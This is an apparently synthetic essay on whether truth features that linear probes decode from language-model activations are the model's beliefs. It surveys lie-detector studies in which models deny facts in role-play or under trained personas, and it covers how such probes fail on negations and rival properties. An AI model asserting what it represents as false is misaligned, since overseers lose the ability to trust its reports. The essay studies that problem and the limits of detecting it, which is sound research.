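# When a Decodable Internal Feature Counts as a Model's Belief

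## What do lie detection and latent-knowledge research assume?

As a large language model processes text, its parts compute lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier, or probe, can often predict from these numbers alone whether a sentence in the input is true. Researchers build such probes mainly to detect lies, in which a model asserts what it believes to be false, and to find latent knowledge, which is information inside a model that its answers do not reveal. Both projects tend to treat the probe's output as what the model believes. Whether that is right is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one.

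In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it was "a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer" and asked whether the Earth travels around the Sun once each year. The model denied it in character but answered correctly as an ordinary helpful assistant. The researchers also trained a probe on the model's activations. Across 15 characters of this kind, the probe scored a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one about 98% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), even when both answers followed the same role-play instruction. If the model answers "No" while the probe typically classes the statement as true, is the model lying?

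On a common definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so whether the astronomer's denial is a lie depends on what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues stipulate that the model's "default belief" is whatever it consistently states as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they sampled five answers per question to check for consistency. By that rule, the denial is a lie. Someone who thinks that the model has adopted the astronomer's view, or that it has no view at all, will disagree, and the probe's score does not obviously settle which view is right.

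### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in layers. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers) for each one. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds and from which later layers read. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the step for layer ℓ as:

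h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ−1) is the residual stream entering the layer and h(ℓ) is the stream leaving it. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A probe may therefore succeed at layer 20 only because layer 8 wrote something that no later layer has removed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that a layer with high probe accuracy need not be where the model forms the concept. In most current language models, an activation also depends only on the text up to that point, so the activation at "The" in "The Earth is round" cannot reflect whether the sentence is true. Researchers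 therefore usually probe the end of a statement, where the activation can reflect all of it.

### What a probe computes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias b:

s = w·h + b

The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1. The probe classes the statement as true if p exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when s is positive. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (2, −1), with weights (1.5, 0.5) and a bias of −1. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p would be about 0.82, so the probe would class the statement as true. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

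To train the probe, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the probe's outputs match the labels. They then test the probe on new statements. The model does not change, and it never receives the probe's output.

A feature is a pattern or direction in a model's activations. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations better than chance on new data, and the feature can then be called decodable too. A truth feature is one from which a probe can predict whether a statement is true. The name describes what a researcher can do with the feature and doesn't imply anything about what the model believes.

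Two early studies seemed to show that truth features reveal a model's beliefs. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They trained probes, which were small networks with three hidden layers, and tested each one on a topic it had not been trained on. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% depending on the model. One of the same models, when given worked examples and asked to judge the statements, did little better than guessing.

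Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, dispensed with labels altogether. They attached both "Yes" and "No" to each question and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this quantity small:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. The second rules out the easy solution of giving 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When a string of wrongly answered questions came before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held up (82.1% before, 83.8% after). It is natural to say that the model still knew the answer but had stopped giving it.

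Even if the description is right, a probe's p is not the model's own degree of confidence, as the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann point out in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Training penalises only the probe for its probabilities. The label-free method's formula also pushes p towards 0 or 1, however confident the model is.

### The inference from probe to lie

Set out in full, the reasoning that leads from a probe to an accusation of lying has four steps:

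1. A probe predicts from a model's activations, on new data, that a statement is true.
2. So the model represents the statement as true.
3. So the model believes the statement.
4. So if the model's answer contradicts the statement, the model is lying or withholding what it knows.

Only step 1 is a measurement. Few papers state the other steps, but their wording often implies them. Azaria and Mitchell hold that testing on unseen topics forces their probe "to extract the LLM's internal belief". Burns and colleagues say their method searches for "implicit, internal 'beliefs' or 'knowledge'", with their own quotation marks around the key words. Levinstein and Herrmann, who are sceptical of the results, call the general strategy "a form of mind-reading". The philosophical overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) does not quite attribute belief to the model. It reports a probe that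 classifies statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that "the model is determining the truth of a statement" by the middle of its processing.

More recent papers continue the habit. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they help as one auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They call the strong hope the implicit target of most earlier work and find it well out of reach of current methods. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, train probes to predict a model's final answer while it is still writing out its reasoning, and refer to the model's "internal belief". Their evidence doesn't come only from probes, since they also cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. On easy questions, both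 methods predict the final answer well before the written reasoning reveals it.

Other authors use the word "belief" but disclaim part of its meaning. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, treat a probe's score as the model's "internal reckoning" of truth, and explain in a footnote that they use "belief" as an operational shorthand. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) warns that "Decodability is not the finding," but has a probe for "the belief" that a user's request is ambiguous. The probe's training labels record whether the request really is ambiguous, so calling what it detects a belief assumes that the model's view matches the facts.

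Step 2 depends on what successful decoding shows and on whether a representation needs a reader, a part of the system whose behaviour depends on the feature. Philosophers call this part a "consumer", and consumer theories hold that representation requires one. Step 3 depends on what belief requires beyond representation. Both steps also depend on facts about the network, such as which of its parts can read a feature and whether changing a truth feature changes the model's behaviour in a fitting way. Step 4 depends on how we define lying and on whether information that a model never uses can count as its knowledge. The latter question matters for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows where people cannot check.

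One argument for steps 2 and 3 does not rest on the probe. Azaria and Mitchell reason that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. For example, a correction is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth", while a remark about other planets is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann agree that tracking truth could be useful for prediction, but they regard whether models do it as an empirical question. If the argument works, it is a reason to expect that the model uses some truth feature, but a much weaker reason to think that a particular probe has found that feature.

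### A feature that nothing reads

The inference comes under most strain when a probe reads a feature perfectly and nothing in the model reads it at all. Linear algebra shows how this can happen. Inside an MLP, the network expands the residual stream into a longer vector a, and then multiplies a by a matrix W to get back to the usual length. This multiplication is the only route by which a affects anything else. Now take a direction v for which Wv = 0. For any number c,

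W(a + cv) = Wa + cWv = Wa

so the model's output is the same whatever the activation's position along v. Such directions are plentiful. If a has 16,384 numbers and the residual stream has 4,096, at least 12,288 independent directions vanish in this way. Should the truth of statements happen to vary along one of them, a probe on a could reach 100% accuracy and the model would behave exactly as if the feature were missing.

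Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction "causally disconnected" if it differs between two prompts but no later component responds to it. They found that such directions made up a substantial part of the features that researchers' search methods pick out in real models. Their examples concerned the position of names in a sentence and the recall of facts, so they do not show that any published truth probe reads a disconnected direction. Even if a probe did, the model might still use information about truth, because the same information might also lie along a second direction that later layers read.

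A recent experiment comes close to the hard case but does not quite reach it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth from the activations of Google's Gemma-9B with an AUROC of 1.000. In a version of the model trained with rewards, adding the probe's direction to the residual stream during a run made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even with large additions. The paper concludes that the probe's success shows that the truth is decodable, not that the model uses it. It also notes that the intervention pushed every case the same way, so the results could not distinguish a general bias towards one answer from real use of the truth feature. The model may have a mechanism for reading this feature that the experiment failed to engage.

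It helps here to separate two kinds of inactivity. A feature is unread if no part of the model depends on it, on any input in the model's range of use. A feature is dormant if no part of the model depends on it in the case at hand, though some part does in other cases. Suppose a model is translating "The Earth orbits the Sun" into French. A truth feature may make no difference to the translation and still determine the answer when a user asks whether the sentence is correct. During the translation it is dormant. Most of what people believe is idle at any given moment in much the same way, so dormancy is a weak reason to deny that a feature is a belief. (Makelov and colleagues use "dormant" differently, for a direction that could change the output but has the same value on both prompts.)

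If a sound intervention on a feature has no effect on a task, the feature was idle on that task. But to show that a feature is unread, a researcher needs either a guarantee from the network's structure, as with the vanishing directions above, or evidence from a wide range of inputs.

### Representation, content and belief

Talk of "what the model believes" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

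Theories disagree about whether a model must use a decodable feature for it to count as a representation. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise observes that decoding information does not establish that the model uses it. Some theories count such leftover information as a representation, while others treat it as a by-product from which an observer can infer something, as one infers a tree's age from its rings.

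Even if a feature is a representation, its content may be unclear. A feature that separates true from false statements in a training set might represent truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann list many other properties that would separate them as well, including "commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Von Klinski and colleagues tested a less obvious alternative, that the feature represents whether an answer follows instructions. They gave models sums such as 7 + 6, told them to answer in square brackets, and compared the probe's score for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with its score for "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, almost all the earlier probes ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction above correct answers that broke it. One probe trained only on plain true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.07, nearly a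 complete inversion. It therefore seems premature to say that this probe reads the model's view of what is true.

A representation can have the right content without being a belief. It might, for example, be part of a supposition or of a record of what a fictional character thinks. Cooney and colleagues raise the same doubt about behaviour. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, might say it while believing otherwise, or might have picked up a reflex with no underlying belief.

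The interpretation of results from Sturgeon and colleagues depends on the answer to this last question. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and probed it on falsehoods that those figures would have accepted, using a scale on which 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. After simple training on in-character answers, the scores rose by only 0.05, and the model defended the falsehoods under challenge 14% of the time. A deeper form of character training raised the scores by 0.124, still a small part of the distance to the average for true statements, but the model defended the falsehoods 62% of the time. If the probe measures belief, this second model mostly defends claims that it disbelieves. But if belief is a matter of what a system stands by and reasons from, the model has come a good way towards believing the falsehoods, and the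 probe has largely failed to detect the change.

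## What does it show that a feature can be decoded?

When a probe classifies new statements correctly, the activations must carry information about whether those statements are true. "Information" here means only that knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the statements' truth. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) treats training a probe as a way to estimate this mutual information. The estimate errs low, so a probe's score can set a lower bound on how much information the activations carry.

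### How a probe's loss sets a minimum

Write T for a statement's label, true or false, and A for the activation that the statement produces. The uncertainty about T before anyone looks at A is its entropy, in bits:

H(T) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)

The sum runs over the two labels. If half the statements are true, each P(t) is 0.5 and H(T) is exactly 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T|A) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation and draws the best possible conclusion from it. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

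I(T;A) = H(T) − H(T|A)

Nobody can calculate H(T|A) directly for a real model, because nobody knows the true probability of each label given each possible activation. A probe supplies an upper limit instead. For every statement it gives the correct label some probability q, and its cross-entropy loss L is the average of −log₂ q. That average splits into two parts:

L = H(T|A) + D

D is the average extra cost of using the probe's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is never negative, because no other probabilities have a lower expected loss than the true ones. So H(T|A) is at most L, and

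I(T;A) ≥ H(T) − L

Suppose a probe has a loss of 0.2 bits on new statements, half of them true. The activations then carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about the label, out of a possible 1. A probe that always gave the correct label a probability of 87% would have about this loss. The statements must be new because a probe can reach a loss near zero on its training set by memorising the answers.

A bad loss proves much less. Take a probe that is always 99.9% confident and is right on 90% of statements. Its confident mistakes raise the loss to almost 1 bit, so the guaranteed information is almost zero. Lowering its confidence to 90% would reduce the loss to 0.47 bits and raise the guarantee to 0.53 bits. The activations are the same in both cases, so a failed probe never shows that the information is absent.

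### Why information is weak evidence of representation

A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot carry more information about the label than the text does. The text of an unambiguous statement already carries all of that information, because its wording determines whether it is true. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because the measure allows unlimited computation for decryption. By this measure, the 0.8 bits in a middle layer could already have been in the text.

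A network can also keep information that it doesn't need. Belinkov's review describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Several other studies in the review obtained surprisingly good probe scores from untrained networks with random weights.

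The worry about random networks seems weaker for truth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four kinds on the trained model. Training evidently put the information into a form that simple probes can decode, at least for this topic. But that information may concern what people commonly say or believe about animals rather than truth as such, because a random network has learned nothing about either.

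Another worry is that the probe computes the answer itself. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's opinions. A powerful probe might likewise compute an answer from the activations that the model never works out.

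In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task as a check for this. For a property of words, such as part of speech, researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a large probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, its selectivity is 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so its result is more informative about the model. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity, which is one reason researchers now prefer them.

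Truth is a property of whole sentences, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for such properties. Shuffling the labels is a related check that shows how high a score chance can produce. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, took 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" and found the main direction in which a small model's activations differed within pairs. At the layer where this direction worked best, its AUROC was 0.938. He then randomly swapped the labels within pairs and repeated the whole procedure 200 times. The average AUROC was 0.588, above the 0.5 one might expect, because the best of many layers can score well by chance. None of the 200 runs reached 0.938.

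Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov summarises, recommend the most complex probe available rather than a simple one. The bound above shows why, since a lower loss guarantees a higher minimum for the information the activations carry. Their advice is good for measuring that information, but how easily a system could access it seems more relevant to questions about representation.

Usable information, which Hewitt and colleagues develop from earlier work by Xu and others, measures this. Researchers first fix a family V of permitted probes, for example all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(T|A), is then the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can approach, and the usable information is

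I_V(A→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|A)

where H_V(T) is the lowest loss without access to the activation. If V contains every possible function, this is mutual information again. If V contains only linear probes, decrypting a document can greatly increase the usable information about its topic, although the mutual information stays the same. A linear probe with a loss of 0.2 bits on balanced labels therefore shows that at least 0.8 bits are usable by linear probes, a more interesting result than the original bound.

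Some of that information may still come directly from the words, so Hewitt and colleagues also compare two probes. One receives the word embeddings (the vectors from which the model starts) and the activation, the other the embeddings and a row of zeros. The difference in their performance measures what the activation adds. Vicidomini shows that words can leak into a truth probe. When he took readings at the word that made a sentence true or false, a probe on the embeddings had an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models, where chance is 0.5. He removed the leak by adding a full stop and reading the activation there, so that both sentences in a pair ended with the same token.

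These controls all measure what a probe can do. They can show that a model's processing has made it easier to decode whether a statement is true, but not that any part of the model uses that information.

### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists debated what decoding shows before researchers began probing language models for truth. In multivariate pattern analysis, they train a classifier on recordings of brain activity and test whether it can identify, for example, which kind of picture a person was looking at. *Canonical template tracking*, a neuroimaging paper, states a common interpretation, that decoding above chance gives information about the content of the brain's representations.

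Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false and that decodability is a poor guide to content, though they also suggest ways to improve the inference. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* also raises four conceptual challenges to claims about representation based on that method.

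The scientist's classifier in these experiments is outside the brain, and it may succeed by combining signals that no brain region combines. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) avoid this problem by defining representation partly in terms of use. On their definition, a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey information about it to downstream regions, which use that information to produce successful behaviour. On this view, a decoding result is at most part of the case for representation, because it does not show that downstream regions use the information.

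Language model researchers are better placed than researchers who use brain scans to test whether a system uses the information decoded from it. They can record every activation exactly, whereas a brain scan blurs together the activity of many thousands of neurons, and they can change an activation in the middle of a run to see what happens. But in both fields, decoding information from a system doesn't by itself show that the system represents it.

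### From held-out topics to negations

The argument so far has assumed that the probe decodes truth. Azaria and Mitchell's tests on unseen topics give some support for this, since a probe that had only learned facts about cities should fail on "The hyena has a freshwater habitat".

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and again got good results, with 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts, depending on the layer. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. On statements about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

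If a probe ignored the word "doesn't" and judged the rest of the sentence, its answers would be reversed and its accuracy would drop from 82% to about 18%. The actual scores fell between 18% and the 50% expected from guessing, so the probes seem to have responded partly to something like how well "earth", "orbits" and "sun" go together. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60% after the researchers added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

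### Consistency without labels

The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues builds in negation by training a probe on contrast pairs, the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in truth. To remove the effect of the word, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train the probe to keep two terms small: the consistency loss, (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², and the confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The training does not determine which side of the probe means "true". In their evaluations, the researchers tried both options and kept the more accurate one, so the lowest possible accuracy is 50%.

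Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that consistency rules out almost nothing, contrary to the hope that few features other than truth would behave so consistently. For any yes-or-no property g of questions, with g(q) equal to 1 or 0, a probe can give p⁺ = g(q) and p⁻ = 1 − g(q). The consistency loss is then (g(q) − g(q))² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is 0. The probe is therefore optimal even if g is only whether the question has an even number of letters.

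The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training does find. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of them learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a less artificial version, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, on whether the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

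The second experiment is suggestive but a little unfair. Its prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so the model had good reason to predict that the next speaker would agree with her. Still, someone looking for what a model knows doesn't want to find what a character in the text thinks, and the loss doesn't distinguish the two.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a simpler failure when they trained probes of this kind on plain statements and their negations. The probes reached very low losses, but their accuracies were only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned which sentence contained the negation, a difference that subtracting the averages should have removed.

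### A direction that survives negation

A reply came in 2024 from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*. They argued that earlier probes failed on negations because two directions are involved, and that one of them does track truth in both kinds of sentence. In their model, the activation at the end of a statement is roughly

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p (the polarity) is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G works the same way in both kinds of sentence. The effect of t_P reverses when the sentence contains a negation.

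The algebra explains the strange scores. Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained only on these will point roughly that way. Among negated statements they differ along t_G − t_P. The gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negations is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false negations above true ones. If they are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negations. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets researchers separate t_G from t_P and use t_G alone.

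A LessWrong summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that the resulting detector was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, where an ordinary linear probe was 79% accurate. (The abstract on the conference's website gives 95% and 82%.) Later work found the same basic pattern in other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction that Vicidomini trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.954. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the general direction to the much larger Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations. It ranked every true statement above every false one, both among affirmative statements and among negated ones.

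How badly negation affects probes seems to depend on the layer and the model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes got negations almost exactly backwards. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%, the condition under which the formula predicts a reversal. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and such probes handled negations well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a passing stage in the model's processing.

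However, depth cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed the last few layers of their model. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the model itself. Their probes, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negations for all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard, but the trend fits the idea that weaker models have no consistent truth feature for a probe to find.

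A truth direction that holds up under negation can still fail on other kinds of input. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts did badly on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, but one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present along a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the direction, and in some layers the new direction was nearly perpendicular to the original. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, report that probes transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie but poorly to longer ones. It would be safer to say that a model has several truth features,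 each reliable over some range of inputs, than that it has one truth direction.

### The rivals that remain

If a feature still works on negated statements, that rules out some alternatives to truth, such as "true and contains no negation", but not others. Most people believe "the Earth orbits the Sun" and do not believe "the Earth does not orbit the Sun", so a feature for "commonly believed" flips with negation just as truth does. The same goes for several other properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, including "true and can be easily verified online", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". When asked on LessWrong whether t_G might be a combination of other features, Bürger's team said they could not rule this out, and pointed to how well t_G carried over to new topics and settings.

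Common belief is one of the easier rivals to test, because it differs from the truth on popular misconceptions, which researchers can label with confidence. Vicidomini's direction had an AUROC of 0.792 on a collection of plain facts alone, but only 0.638 on a mixture that included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. He attributes the drop to the variety of the material, but a direction that partly followed popular belief would also do worse on that mixture.

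"Easily verified" and "accepted by the scientific community" are harder to rule out, because researchers rely on verification and scientific agreement to write the labels. A training set cannot contain many truths that nobody has been able to check, but those are the cases where people most want to find latent knowledge.

Sorting statements by something other than truth can introduce another explanation for a probe's success. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) extends the contrast-pair method to 16 models and checks whether a probe treats a statement and its opposite consistently. One of its measures, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both or rejects both. The index is 0.77 when the probe assigns the two statements probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88, and 0.20 when it assigns them 0.92 and 0.14.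 Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the scores considerably, so the probes were responding to more than sentence structure. But the statements were pairs such as "Black people are inferior" and its negation, sorted into harmful and safe rather than true and false. A probe could separate these by detecting what is socially acceptable to assert, another property on Levinstein and Herrmann's list.

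Researchers can also give a feature a slightly wrong name and be unable to tell from a probe's accuracy alone. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. If the researchers had stopped at the first result, they would have decoded, with above-chance accuracy, a property close to the one the network used but not the same. Similarly, a feature of a language model that researchers label "true" may represent a property that is close to truth but different from it.

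Finally, a model's beliefs differ from the truth whenever the model is mistaken. A probe that read those beliefs should output "true" for a falsehood that the model accepts, but the training labels would count that output as an error. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 32% of a sample of 200 factual prompts, yet Vicidomini's full linear probe had an AUROC of 0.854 on statements from the same collection. Part of the difference arises because ranking a true answer above a false one is easier than producing it. The 32% is also a lower bound on what the model knows, since it may know a fact and continue the sentence some other way. The rest of the difference could reflect knowledge that the completions did not reveal, or the probe could be combining weak associations that the model itself never combines into a judgment.

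## Why might a representation need a reader?

Anyone who counts the rings in a tree stump can estimate how long the tree lived. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the rings carry information about the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them. The rings therefore represent nothing to the tree, though they can represent its age to an onlooker.

A researcher who probes a model has to decide how to interpret its features, just as someone who counts a tree's rings has to decide how to interpret the rings. A tree that lived through severe droughts and fires may have fewer rings than years, so the count gives the age only if the climate was normal. If scientists choose which conditions count as normal, they get a theory of what the rings represent for scientists. To know what a model believes, we need a theory of what its features represent for the model.

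Consumer theories try to explain what makes a state a representation by looking at what the rest of the system does with it. Their appeal rests partly on intuitions about trees, but they also offer a solution to a problem that correlation cannot solve.

### What correlation leaves open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) begins with a deliberately crude theory, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose a small fox makes Joan think that there is a cat in front of her. Cats are then not the only cause of that state, so on this theory it must mean something like "cat or small fox" rather than "cat", and Joan has made no mistake. Every apparent error adds to the list of things the state correctly represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in such contents.

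Replacing strict causes with statistical correlations doesn't help much. Suppose that when a certain brain state occurs, there is an eagle nearby 60% of the time and a crow, but no eagle, 30% of the time. There is then an eagle or a crow nearby 90% of the time, so if the state represented whatever it correlated with most reliably, it would represent "eagle or crow" rather than "eagle". Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adds that the best correlates of a mental state are often other things in the head. My belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that I have been thinking about food than that there is milk in the fridge.

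Truth features have the same problem, because true statements also tend to be widely believed and accepted by experts. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise it against a different claim, that large models trained on different data come to represent a single underlying reality. The evidence for that claim is similar structure in the models' activations, which they argue cannot show why a state has one content rather than another, or what would make it an error. Better test statements can separate truth from a particular rival property, but they can't explain how the feature itself could be wrong, since even a weak correlation is not a mistake.

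*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that suggests why a representation might need a reader. A person puts on prism glasses that flip what she sees. Her visual states carry as much information about where things are as they did before, yet she reaches to the left for an object on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents the object's position, but the error shows up only when another part of her, which controls her arm, acts on the visual state.

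### Millikan's theory

Ruth Millikan set out the first full theory of this kind in 1984. In her view, every representation has a producer that generates it and a consumer, or reader, that responds to it in specific ways. Natural selection or learning must have shaped the two to work together.

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the signal's producer, and the others are its readers. With mental representations, the producer and reader are parts of the same animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the motor system that shoots out the tongue reads it.

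The theory depends on the idea of a proper function. Roughly, a thing's proper function is what earlier things of its type did that led selection to preserve the type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, so only pumping is their function. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Millikan uses this difference between what a thing is for and what it does to explain how a representation can be wrong.

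To find out what a beaver's splash means, one starts with its readers, the beavers that dive in response. Diving has the function of getting them away from danger. Many past dives achieved nothing and wasted energy, but beavers still dive because other dives saved beavers and so helped to preserve the habit. For those dives to work as they did, there had to be danger near the splash. Millikan calls this a Normal condition, with a capital N because it need not be common and only has to have held when the behaviour succeeded.

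The last element is a mapping rule, which pairs each signal in a set with a state of the world. A splash at place l and time t maps onto danger at place l and time t, so changing where or when the splash occurs changes what it represents. Honeybees have a richer rule. A bee returning from a source of nectar performs a dance whose direction and duration vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling might mean that nectar is 400 metres away in the direction of the sun.

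The disjunction problem now has an answer. Suppose a falling branch startles a beaver into splashing. The splash is false because it is supposed to map onto danger and there is none. However often harmless branches cause splashes, they don't become part of what a splash means, because diving away from them never helped beavers.

The frog's signal works the same way. The prey-catching system has the function of supplying food. When earlier systems did this in the way that led selection to preserve them, there was food at the place the signal indicated. So the signal means roughly "frog food there, now", and a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has misrepresented it. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity, but these are present whether or not the signal occurs, so several interpreters exclude them from its content. (Karen Neander, who starts from what the visual system responds to, thinks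 that the signal means something closer to "small, dark, moving thing".)

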